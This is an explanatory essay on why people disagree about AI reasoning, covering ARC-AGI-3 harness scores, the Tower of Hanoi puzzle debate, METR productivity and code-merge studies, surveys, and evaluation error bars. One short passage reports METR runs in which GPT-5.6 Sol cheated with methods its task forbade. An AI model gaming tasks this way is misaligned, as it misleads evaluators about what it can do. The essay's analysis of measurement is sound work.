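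GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took both tests on the semi-private games. These are the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by how much reasoning the testers requested:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost of Standard run | Cost of adapter run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
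| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The two figures people quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness (EconoTimes, 2026). At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to 60 at medium. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so the small differences within the adapter column mean little.

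Thinking time mattered a lot under the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so the better record of the game probably explains much of the gain, unless the model reasoned in its visible replies.

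The headline on Constantin's article goes too far, though. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. OpenAI's adapter can't explain that rise, because neither run used it. Constantin is right that many outlets mixed the two harnesses when they compared 99.9% with 7.8%. They credited the new model with an improvement that came partly from the change of harness.

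*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. It also gives the Standard scores of two rivals. The figure listed below as Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. That score presumably came from the adapter, because it is well above the model's Standard score.

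| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes which model comes first, so someone who prefers OpenAI's model and someone who prefers Anthropic's can each cite official scores that put their favourite first.

### Which question each score answers

The argument for a common harness is that it makes scores comparable. If one model gets a better memory than another, a difference in their scores may be due to the memory. ARC Prize says it tries to use the same procedure for every test-taker, human or machine, so that nobody benefits from extra information or strategy.

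The same harness can suit one model better than another. The Decoder describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. Comparing models with people is also awkward when the harness discards a model's reasoning after each move, because human players can remember what they were thinking.

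A harness fitted to the model is closer to what customers use. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. Testing them without that reasoning gives an accurate result for those conditions, which may matter to someone who will use the models that way, but it is a poor guide to what they can do. However, with a fitted harness, each company's score also reflects its own engineering, some of which outsiders can't inspect.

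The Standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down, using the same software as competing models. The adapter score measures how well the system OpenAI sells can play. The adapter score is better evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind at all, because the adapter supplied no knowledge of the games. The Standard score is more useful to a developer who plans to run several companies' models through one simple interface.

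*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, in a harness built for the benchmark. Its agents test guesses about a game with short batches of moves. They then write confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available when the context window fills up. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using one graphics card for nine hours. This is evidence of what skilled people can get out of a modest model, not of how Qwen would score on its own.

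None of these scores shows how far the ability extends. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release of Astra the start of an "AGI era", meaning artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize said it was not claiming AGI, but reported that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels and wrote compact logical notes on how each game worked.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive. He felt vindicated by those notes, having argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He did not accept the result as proof of AGI. He wanted to know how robust the ability was, and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His reservation is fair, since all 135 games share a format, give clear feedback when the player wins, and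 allow unlimited thought between moves. Outsiders can check his prediction about open-ended tasks now that people use the model.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A similar dispute a year earlier was about puzzles that fit in a single reply. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, several of whom had worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. To find out what reasoning models gain from writing out their thoughts, they chose four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time.

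In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of counters and restacking blocks. The models had to write out every move without tools, and a simulator checked the moves.

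The Apple team compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, with similar models that answered directly. The direct models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of all the models dropped to zero.

The collapse looked worse because the reasoning models began using fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty left. It also looked worse because giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out. In *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, Marcus wrote that the puzzle paper had all but destroyed the popular idea that such models reason reliably.

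The main objection was that the larger puzzles tested how much a model can write. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves:

M(n) = 2·M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disc roughly doubles the answer. The table assumes ten tokens per move. The last column shows the chance of a perfect list for a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, if its errors are independent:

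| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Apple allowed Claude and DeepSeek R1 up to 64,000 tokens, so on these assumptions a list of moves for 13 discs could not fit. No model could have passed those items by writing out the moves, so failing them is not evidence about a model's reasoning.

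Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this objection in a short reply that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the list was too long, and the simulator counted this as a failure. When he asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. That shows they could express the procedure, though they may have recalled the program, since it is a standard textbook exercise.

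Lawsen also noticed that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With three seats in the boat, at most five pairs can get across, but Apple included puzzles with six or more pairs and marked the models wrong on them.

He later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes of its own. Its point about unsolvable items is still correct. Its point about length explains fewer of the failures than many readers supposed, because the models were already failing at around eight to ten discs, where the list of moves takes up a small part of the 64,000 tokens. The unsolvable crossings also don't explain why Claude failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, when it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the model had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

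The last column of the table suggests another explanation for the failures at ten discs. A model that can carry out the procedure but makes one error in a thousand moves will fail most of the time. Its score would fall sharply within a few discs, even with the same method. Such errors can't be the whole explanation, since they don't explain why the models thought less as the puzzles grew. The models may not have attempted the full list of moves because it was too long, which would be a failure of effort or obedience more than of logic. Apple's scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

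Later tests gave each side some support. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single reply had to hold the whole list of moves. The models still went wrong at around eight discs, which supports Apple. On River Crossing, they handled more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. But the boat must have had at least four seats, and at that size adding pairs makes the puzzle longer without making it much harder, because you can keep sending two pairs over and bringing one pair back.

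In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further by changing the harness. They split a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs into 1,048,575 separate moves. For each move, a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the current position, the last move and the rule for choosing the next one. It answered several times, and the software discarded malformed replies and took a vote among the rest. The system completed the puzzle without error.

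Whether this refutes Apple's result depends on what that result was about. The harness did all the planning and remembering for the model. But the system carried out a procedure a thousand times as long as the one for ten discs, using a weaker model than some of those that had collapsed. The obstacle was therefore the need to keep a long procedure on track in one stretch of text, and software can remove that need.

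Another common reply is that people also make mistakes with eight discs. Marcus agreed that many do, but said we build computers precisely so that they can carry out long, tedious procedures reliably. That is a good reason to want more from a machine, though it shifts the complaint from reasoning to reliability. Apple's experiment is decent evidence that the models of early 2025 could not follow a known procedure in writing for several hundred steps, which is a much narrower finding than the word "illusion" in the paper's title implies.

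### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

The Tower of Hanoi has an answer that everyone accepts, but for most useful work people have to decide what counts as success. That decision can change the result as much as the choice of harness can.

METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by using a method the task did not allow. Counting those runs as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

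Code can also pass its tests legitimately and still be unwanted. Programmers usually check a change by running automatic tests, short programs that compare what the new code does with what it should do. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, is documented and leaves other features intact.

METR first measured the difference between passing automatic tests and being ready to use in August 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks. When researchers read the code, they judged none of it ready to use as it stood. Even the versions that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken to do the task alone. With only 18 tasks, the 38% is uncertain by about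 22 percentage points either way, but the gap between 38% and zero is large.

METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, appeared in March 2026. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, models try to fix reported problems in real software, and automatic tests determine whether they succeed. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025.

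Maintainers' judgments are also imperfect. When METR showed them changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. METR therefore adjusted the agents' approval rates by dividing them by 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The share they would merge averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others had faults that the tests missed, such as breaking something else or failing to fix the problem.

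A company will be disappointed if it reads the benchmark score as the share of its bugs that an agent can fix unattended. A maintainer who has spent a week rejecting agents' changes may underrate the agent. METR warns against treating the gap between the benchmark score and maintainers' decisions as a fixed limit on ability. The agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally read the objections, revise the code and resubmit it.

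## Different users, different models and different meanings of "reasoning"

Two people can also reach opposite verdicts because they use different products for different work, or because they mean different things by "reasoning".

### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who had coined "jagged intelligence", described a growing gap in how people understand AI. As The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* explains, one group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes. The other group used the newest models professionally for programming, mathematics and research, through agents such as Codex and Claude Code. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other.

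His example was that OpenAI's voice mode would get a very simple question wrong, while the company's best Codex model could spend an hour restructuring a whole code base. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that many people didn't realise voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model. It is natural to assume that the AI you can talk to is the company's best. When users asked voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024, which suggests a model about as old as GPT-4o.

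A better model closes only part of the gap between users' verdicts. Karpathy noted that someone who pays $200 a month will still see less improvement in search, writing and advice than in technical work. He said this is because code and proofs are easy to check, and because business customers pay well for programming, so companies put most of their effort there.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, drew a similar contrast between a manager who uses AI as a search engine and an Anthropic employee who works with it all day. They added that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so nobody outside can check some of the progress their staff describe.

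These are informal accounts by well-placed observers, not measurements. Old models can't explain every complaint, since GPT-5 still got the car-wash question wrong on three runs out of ten in February 2026. Heavy users aren't always the better judges, though these accounts make it easy to assume they are.

### What people infer from a few answers

Nobody can try a model on everything, so people extrapolate from the answers they have seen. This works fairly well with other people, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extrapolate from language models' answers.

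The researchers showed each participant a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how an unnamed model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic, and the researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, an older Google model, to find pairs for which they would. They later used it to estimate what people would believe about other questions.

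According to BERT's estimates, people would revise their view of a model 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. They could also revise it in the wrong direction. After seeing Llama-2-70B work out which position a football player ended up in, participants became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it then got wrong.

Vafa and colleagues use an imaginary pair of models to explain how a stronger model can do worse in practice. Both can do all arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable kind that students learn first. A user soon sees A's limits and gives it only arithmetic. B's success with advanced calculus persuades the same user to trust it with all mathematics. If the user asks B equal numbers of the three kinds of question, B gets two-thirds right,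 while A gets everything right. In symbols:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

Here t(x, f) is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x, given the user's impression of f. A benchmark uses the same questions for every model, but a user's choice of questions depends on that impression. B is still more useful to someone who can check its answers, since A's user has to do all the calculus some other way.

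To test this on real models, Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. A model scored higher if people were estimated to trust its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. When both counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When the researchers weighted the score for a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

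At the cautious setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. GPT-4's score therefore means that people would have given it, on average, roughly a 60% chance on questions it went on to fail. The figure is nearly the same for all eight models. Larger models did tend to score lower, but a gap of 0.013, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, could be noise. The data support the more modest conclusion that people were no better at foreseeing a strong model's mistakes than a weak one's. All eight models are now old, and people have had more practice since.

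### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested whether professional experience corrects such misjudgements. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

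The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even at the low end the programmers were wrong to think AI had saved them time.

This result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second study with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, because both intervals include it.

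METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made the time they spent on each task hard to define.

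In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% over all the tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help. This fits METR's view that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains, though 12% is still modest.

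The newer study makes it more likely that a programmer who feels faster with AI is faster. But given the first trial, a programmer's estimate of the time saved is weak evidence of how much AI helps, because work can feel easier without taking less time.

### Which answers people share

People also form opinions from answers that others choose to post. Suppose a model fails on a fraction f of questions, and people post a fraction a of the failures and a fraction b of the successes. Then:

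failures among posts = f·a / (f·a + (1 − f)·b)

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model fails 2% of the time. In one online community, people post one in ten of its failures, because they are funny, and one in a thousand of its successes. About 67% of the posts then show the model failing. In another, people post one in a hundred of its successes, to show what they have built, and one in a thousand of its failures. Only 0.2% of those posts show a failure. Two honest communities can therefore see very different records of the same model. Even if every transcript is genuine, checking the posts one by one wouldn't reveal that they were selected differently.

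The car-wash question became famous because four assistants got it wrong. Few people would have shared a post in which all four correctly said "drive". Vafa and colleagues' estimates suggest that wrong answers also change people's minds more often than right ones. If so, even someone who sees equal numbers of both may end up with too low an opinion of the model.

### Do the public and AI developers see different machines?

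If old products and selective posts explained most of the disagreement, the public should rate today's AI much lower than the people who build it do. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff largely the same questions (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026).

A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes the questions about ability. They covered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. They differed sharply about 2030, and about how much time AI saves them now:

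| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of those with jobs | 75% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they do in their job now | 5% of those with jobs | over half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

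The agreement about the present counts against the strongest version of Karpathy's account, in which most people outside the technical world judge AI by last year's free chatbot. It doesn't refute the account, because the surveys compared the public with one company's staff, not free users with paying ones. Two halves of the public could hold opposite views and still have an average close to the staff's. People may also have answered from the news instead of their own experience. The researchers left out the 12% to 21% of the public, depending on the question, who chose "don't know", which probably removed many people with little experience of AI.

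The last row of the table fits Karpathy's account better. Staff report saving much more time, as you would expect if AI has improved most at the technical work many of them do. But these are people's own estimates, the kind that METR's programmers got wrong.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups seem to disagree more about how fast AI will improve than about what would follow. Staff have watched several generations of models improve and can use some before release, which is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. But people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to join an AI company, and staff have an interest in its success. We can't tell from the surveys how much each of these contributes to their forecasts. When the pollsters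 repeated the question about a Nobel-level discovery with 7,613 US adults in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

Some disagreements that seem to be about today's models may therefore be about future ones. Someone who says "AI can't do science" could mean that it can't do it now, or that they don't expect it to any time soon.

### Three standards for one correct answer

People who have used the same model and agree on all its scores can still disagree about whether it reasons. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59. Some people care about the result, and would say the model reasons if it also gets new sums right. Others care about the process, and want it to follow the rule of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Still others want a machine to think as people do, and will look for the mistakes people make, such as a child's answer of 85 after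 forgetting to carry.

The same three standards can be applied to other ways of getting 95:

| Who or what adds 36 and 59 | Right on new sums? | Carries, as the rule requires? | Slips as people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child using the school method | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| An adult who adds 60 and takes away 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A pocket calculator | Yes | Yes, in binary | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, for small numbers | No | Can't tell from a right answer |

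Haiku gets this sum right, so it does well if judged by results. It fails if judged by process, because it combines a rough estimate of the total with a separately calculated last digit. Judging it by its errors would require a collection of its wrong answers.

The process standard is hard to apply consistently. If only the school method counts, an adult who rounds 59 up to 60 isn't reasoning either. If any dependable procedure counts, Haiku may pass, and the process standard becomes much like the results standard. A calculator would fail the error standard because it makes too few mistakes. That standard makes sense for a psychologist who wants a model of the human mind, or for a user who needs to guess where the next mistake will be, but it is an odd test of whether something can do a sum.

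### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we shouldn't expect AI to fail where people fail. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weigh them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, equally plausible formula might give a very different figure.

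They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". They define outward familiarity as acting as we do, and inward familiarity as doing so by the same mechanisms. By these definitions, Haiku's answer of 95 is outwardly familiar, but the way Haiku reached it is inwardly strange.

Some image-recognition programs can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. Such a mistake would place a program far below us if intelligence were a single scale, but it reveals only a blind spot if intelligence consists of many loosely related abilities. People have blind spots too, as optical illusions show, and nobody takes those as proof that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about success. A high score on an IQ test may go with other abilities in people, but we can't assume that it does in a machine.

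François Chollet interpreted the same unevenness differently in April 2026. "AI does not have general intelligence," he said, according to Cade Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. "What it has is a lot of different skills." Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this contrast because they think general intelligence consists of a broad range of such abilities, in people as well as machines. Chollet puts more weight on learning unfamiliar things efficiently, which is what ARC-AGI-3 tests. Leading models were failing it when he spoke, but GPT-6 Astra had learned most of its games by September. That weakens the evidence for his remark, but what "general" ought to mean is still an open question.

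Calling AI strange can excuse any failure, because if every absurd answer is merely a blind spot, nothing could count against a system's intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly avoid this problem by limiting their claim to one failure or a small range of them. Failure across many kinds of task would still count, though they don't say how many it would take. The comparison with optical illusions is also incomplete, since people know about the common illusions and can allow for them, but few users could have predicted the car-wash mistake.

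A ladder may also be less misleading than they suggest. If models that are better at law are usually better at chemistry and programming too, a single score will predict a good deal about a new model, even though the exact formula for the score is arbitrary. Researchers can measure how closely these abilities go together.

### Can an imitation of reasoning be reasoning?

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) come close to judging by results. They think the parrot metaphor suited early language models but no longer fits those that write out intermediate steps. These models can try an approach, use what they have written to spot a mistake, and try something else, whereas a parrot learns nothing from its own chatter. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they argue that behaviour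 alone can be enough to meet this definition. They add that calling the models parrots may lead the public to underestimate the models and their risks.

They don't claim that the models understand what they write. They think the models' reasoning is brittle because the models lack common sense and a connection to the physical world.

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, whose work Kempt and Lavie discuss, argue that a system that learns only from data can't do strict deduction. People have theories about what causes what, and can reject a claim because it describes something impossible. In Felin and Holweg's view, such a system can't form these expectations. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people don't usually reason like Aristotle or Newton either, but rely on experience and habit, and we still say that they reason. The proofs that models produced in 2026 are more direct evidence against Felin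 and Holweg's claim, because a proof that a computer has checked line by line is a strict deduction, whatever went on inside the model that wrote it.

An experiment that Kempt and Lavie themselves cite raises a harder problem for them. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could solve certain problems with meaningless filler in place of written steps. The model needed the extra tokens, but they didn't have to contain any reasoning. The text that looks like thinking aloud may therefore not be what solves the problem, which makes it unclear why imitating human reasoning should count as reasoning. But the content of the steps does matter for some tasks. GPT-4 did much worse on ciphers when it had to write asterisks instead of letters.

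Kempt and Lavie could give up the claim about imitation and keep the one about results. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether simulated reasoning is like simulated addition, which produces an actual sum, or like a simulated storm, which gets nobody wet.

### The appearance of an explanation

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give priority to the process of reasoning. They concentrate on abduction, the step from an effect to a likely cause. For example, you come home to a wet lawn and suppose that it has rained. A careful person then compares this with other explanations, such as a sprinkler, and looks for evidence that would distinguish between them.

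A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil, and then pick the battery, just as a mechanic would. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model hasn't weighed the causes, but has learned how explanations of car trouble usually go, including the habit of ending with the most likely cause. They say such models have a "stochastic core" and an "abductive appearance". They expect the appearance to fail in unusual cases, such as a patient with a rare combination of symptoms, where the model gives the familiar explanation even though it is wrong.

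A mechanic and a language model might say the same thing about a car battery, but the mechanic can open the bonnet and test it. Floridi and colleagues think models are useful as a source of hypotheses that people then check.

Their argument is weaker on the models' successes. They answer the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tasks by saying that the models may have learned patterns from many similar examples. They also take failures on slightly altered problems as evidence that the models don't reason. If they interpret both successes and failures this way, it is hard to see what result could count against them. A proof of a previously unproved theorem is a difficult case for the reply about learned patterns, since the training data contained no solution to copy. A proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so crediting it with the verification would not explain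 how the proof was found.

They also say that connecting a model to outside tools "only proves the point", because the model can't check its claims alone. But a doctor who orders a blood test can't check a diagnosis alone either. A 2026 agent can make a guess about a bug, run a test and drop the guess when the test fails. This is much of what they say models leave out, though the agent is a model with a harness, not a model alone.

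Floridi and colleagues rely on the word "stochastic" to establish more than it can, as their own example shows. Jones tosses a coin every morning and wears a suit if it lands heads. His clothes look random to his colleagues, but anyone who knows about the coin can predict them exactly. Floridi and colleagues use this to explain that whether something counts as random can depend on how we describe it. Similarly, saying that a model picks its words by chance from a set of probabilities accurately describes how it produces text, but doesn't explain how it calculates those probabilities. That calculation might include steps we would call inference. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it identified Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin. One such step is far from weighing rival explanations, but it shows that a model can draw an inference while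 predicting the next word.

### The part that no score can settle

Tests can provide evidence on all three standards, but we can't use tests to decide which standards something must meet before we say it reasons.

People who disagree about whether a model reasons can find out how much of the dispute is about the word "reasoning" by describing what the model does without using it. Two people might agree that Haiku adds small numbers correctly without carrying, and that its description of its own method is wrong. They can then each predict how it will do on the next hundred sums. A test can settle any difference between their predictions, and if there is none, they disagree only about vocabulary.

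Some disagreements would remain even then, including the one with Bender, Gebru and colleagues over whether anyone means what a model writes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise a related question about moral standing: whether intelligence matters morally in itself, or only because it goes along with the capacity to feel in the creatures we know. In a strange intelligence the two might not occur together, so a system could pass every test of reasoning without having any feelings to consider.

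## Evaluation practice that would narrow the disagreement

A test of two rival predictions will settle little unless both sides agree on the conditions first, because the losing side can blame the prompt, the choice of questions or the harness. Evaluators can rule out most of these excuses before the test starts. For example, suppose an airline wants to know whether Larkspur 3, an invented model, can decide refund requests under the airline's fare rules.

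### From the claim to the test items

The evaluator first writes down whether the claim is about what the model can do, how often it does it, or what method it uses. A programmer considering a refund tool may only need to know whether the model can apply the refund rules at all. A manager who wants to leave the tool unattended needs to know how often the model applies them correctly, and a regulator may want to know whether it applies the rules or just responds to sad stories. Writing this down stops people from answering one of these questions with evidence about another.

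Many benchmarks are vague about what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. *Measuring what Matters* recommends stating what doesn't count when no definition has general support, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

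The next step is to define the population of tasks that the claim covers and a rule for drawing items from it. The airline could sample at random from all the written requests it received last year. Staff who chose from memory would probably pick strange cases, while a salesperson might pick tidy ones, and they would reach different verdicts on the same model. At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review relied partly on items chosen because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple because calculators are banned. A high score therefore doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

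The test also needs controls, which are extra items that would expose a shortcut. Melanie Mitchell considers controls perhaps the most important part of a good test and says AI evaluators largely ignore them. Mitchell sets out six principles from research on infants and animals in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and a 2026 article in AI Magazine. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, test rival explanations with controls, vary the items, investigate mechanisms, distinguish competence from performance, and study failures, including results that go against their own hypothesis.

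Mitchell illustrates the use of controls with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A 1904 study judged the ability genuine because Hans could perform without his trainer. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been using small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

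The airline can write a paired item for each request as a control. If the rules allow refunds within 24 hours of purchase, the customer bought the ticket 20 hours ago in one version and 30 hours ago in the other. A model that approves any request with a sad story will approve both versions, so it will have low selectivity. Controls remove much of the disagreement over whether right answers come from the ability or from a shortcut, but only for shortcuts that somebody thought of.

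Several people should write the instructions independently, and evaluators should run each version more than once. Averaging the results removes disputes that arise because each person tried only one prompt or saw only one answer.

### How large the error bar should be

The numbers of items, runs and wordings determine how precise the score is. Suppose Larkspur 3 decides 70% of 100 requests correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the scores is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits this variance into a part between items, because some are harder than others, and a part between runs, because the model may answer the same item differently each time. All of the 0.21 lies between items for the earlier model X, which always solved the same 70% of questions, and between runs for model Y, which had a 70% chance on every question. Suppose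 that for Larkspur 3, 0.09 lies between items and 0.12 between runs.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. With n items and K runs of each, Miller's formula gives:

standard error = √((0.09 + 0.12 / K) / n)

Miller has no term for wording, but we can add one. If the score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance is 0.05², or 0.0025, and averaging over w wordings divides it by w:

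standard error = √((0.09 + 0.12 / K) / n + 0.0025 / w)

These are the results for 100 items:

| Design | Variance of the score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, ignoring wording | (0.09 + 0.12) / 100 = 0.00210 | 4.6 points | ±9.0 |
| Ten runs, ignoring wording | (0.09 + 0.012) / 100 = 0.00102 | 3.2 points | ±6.3 |
| Ten runs, all with one wording | 0.00102 + 0.0025 = 0.00352 | 5.9 points | ±11.6 |
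| Ten runs, each with its own wording | 0.00102 + 0.00025 = 0.00127 | 3.6 points | ±7.0 |

The last two designs both need 1,000 answers, so the only extra work is writing the additional wordings. An evaluator who used one wording and reported the error as 3.2 points would make the score look nearly twice as precise as it is.

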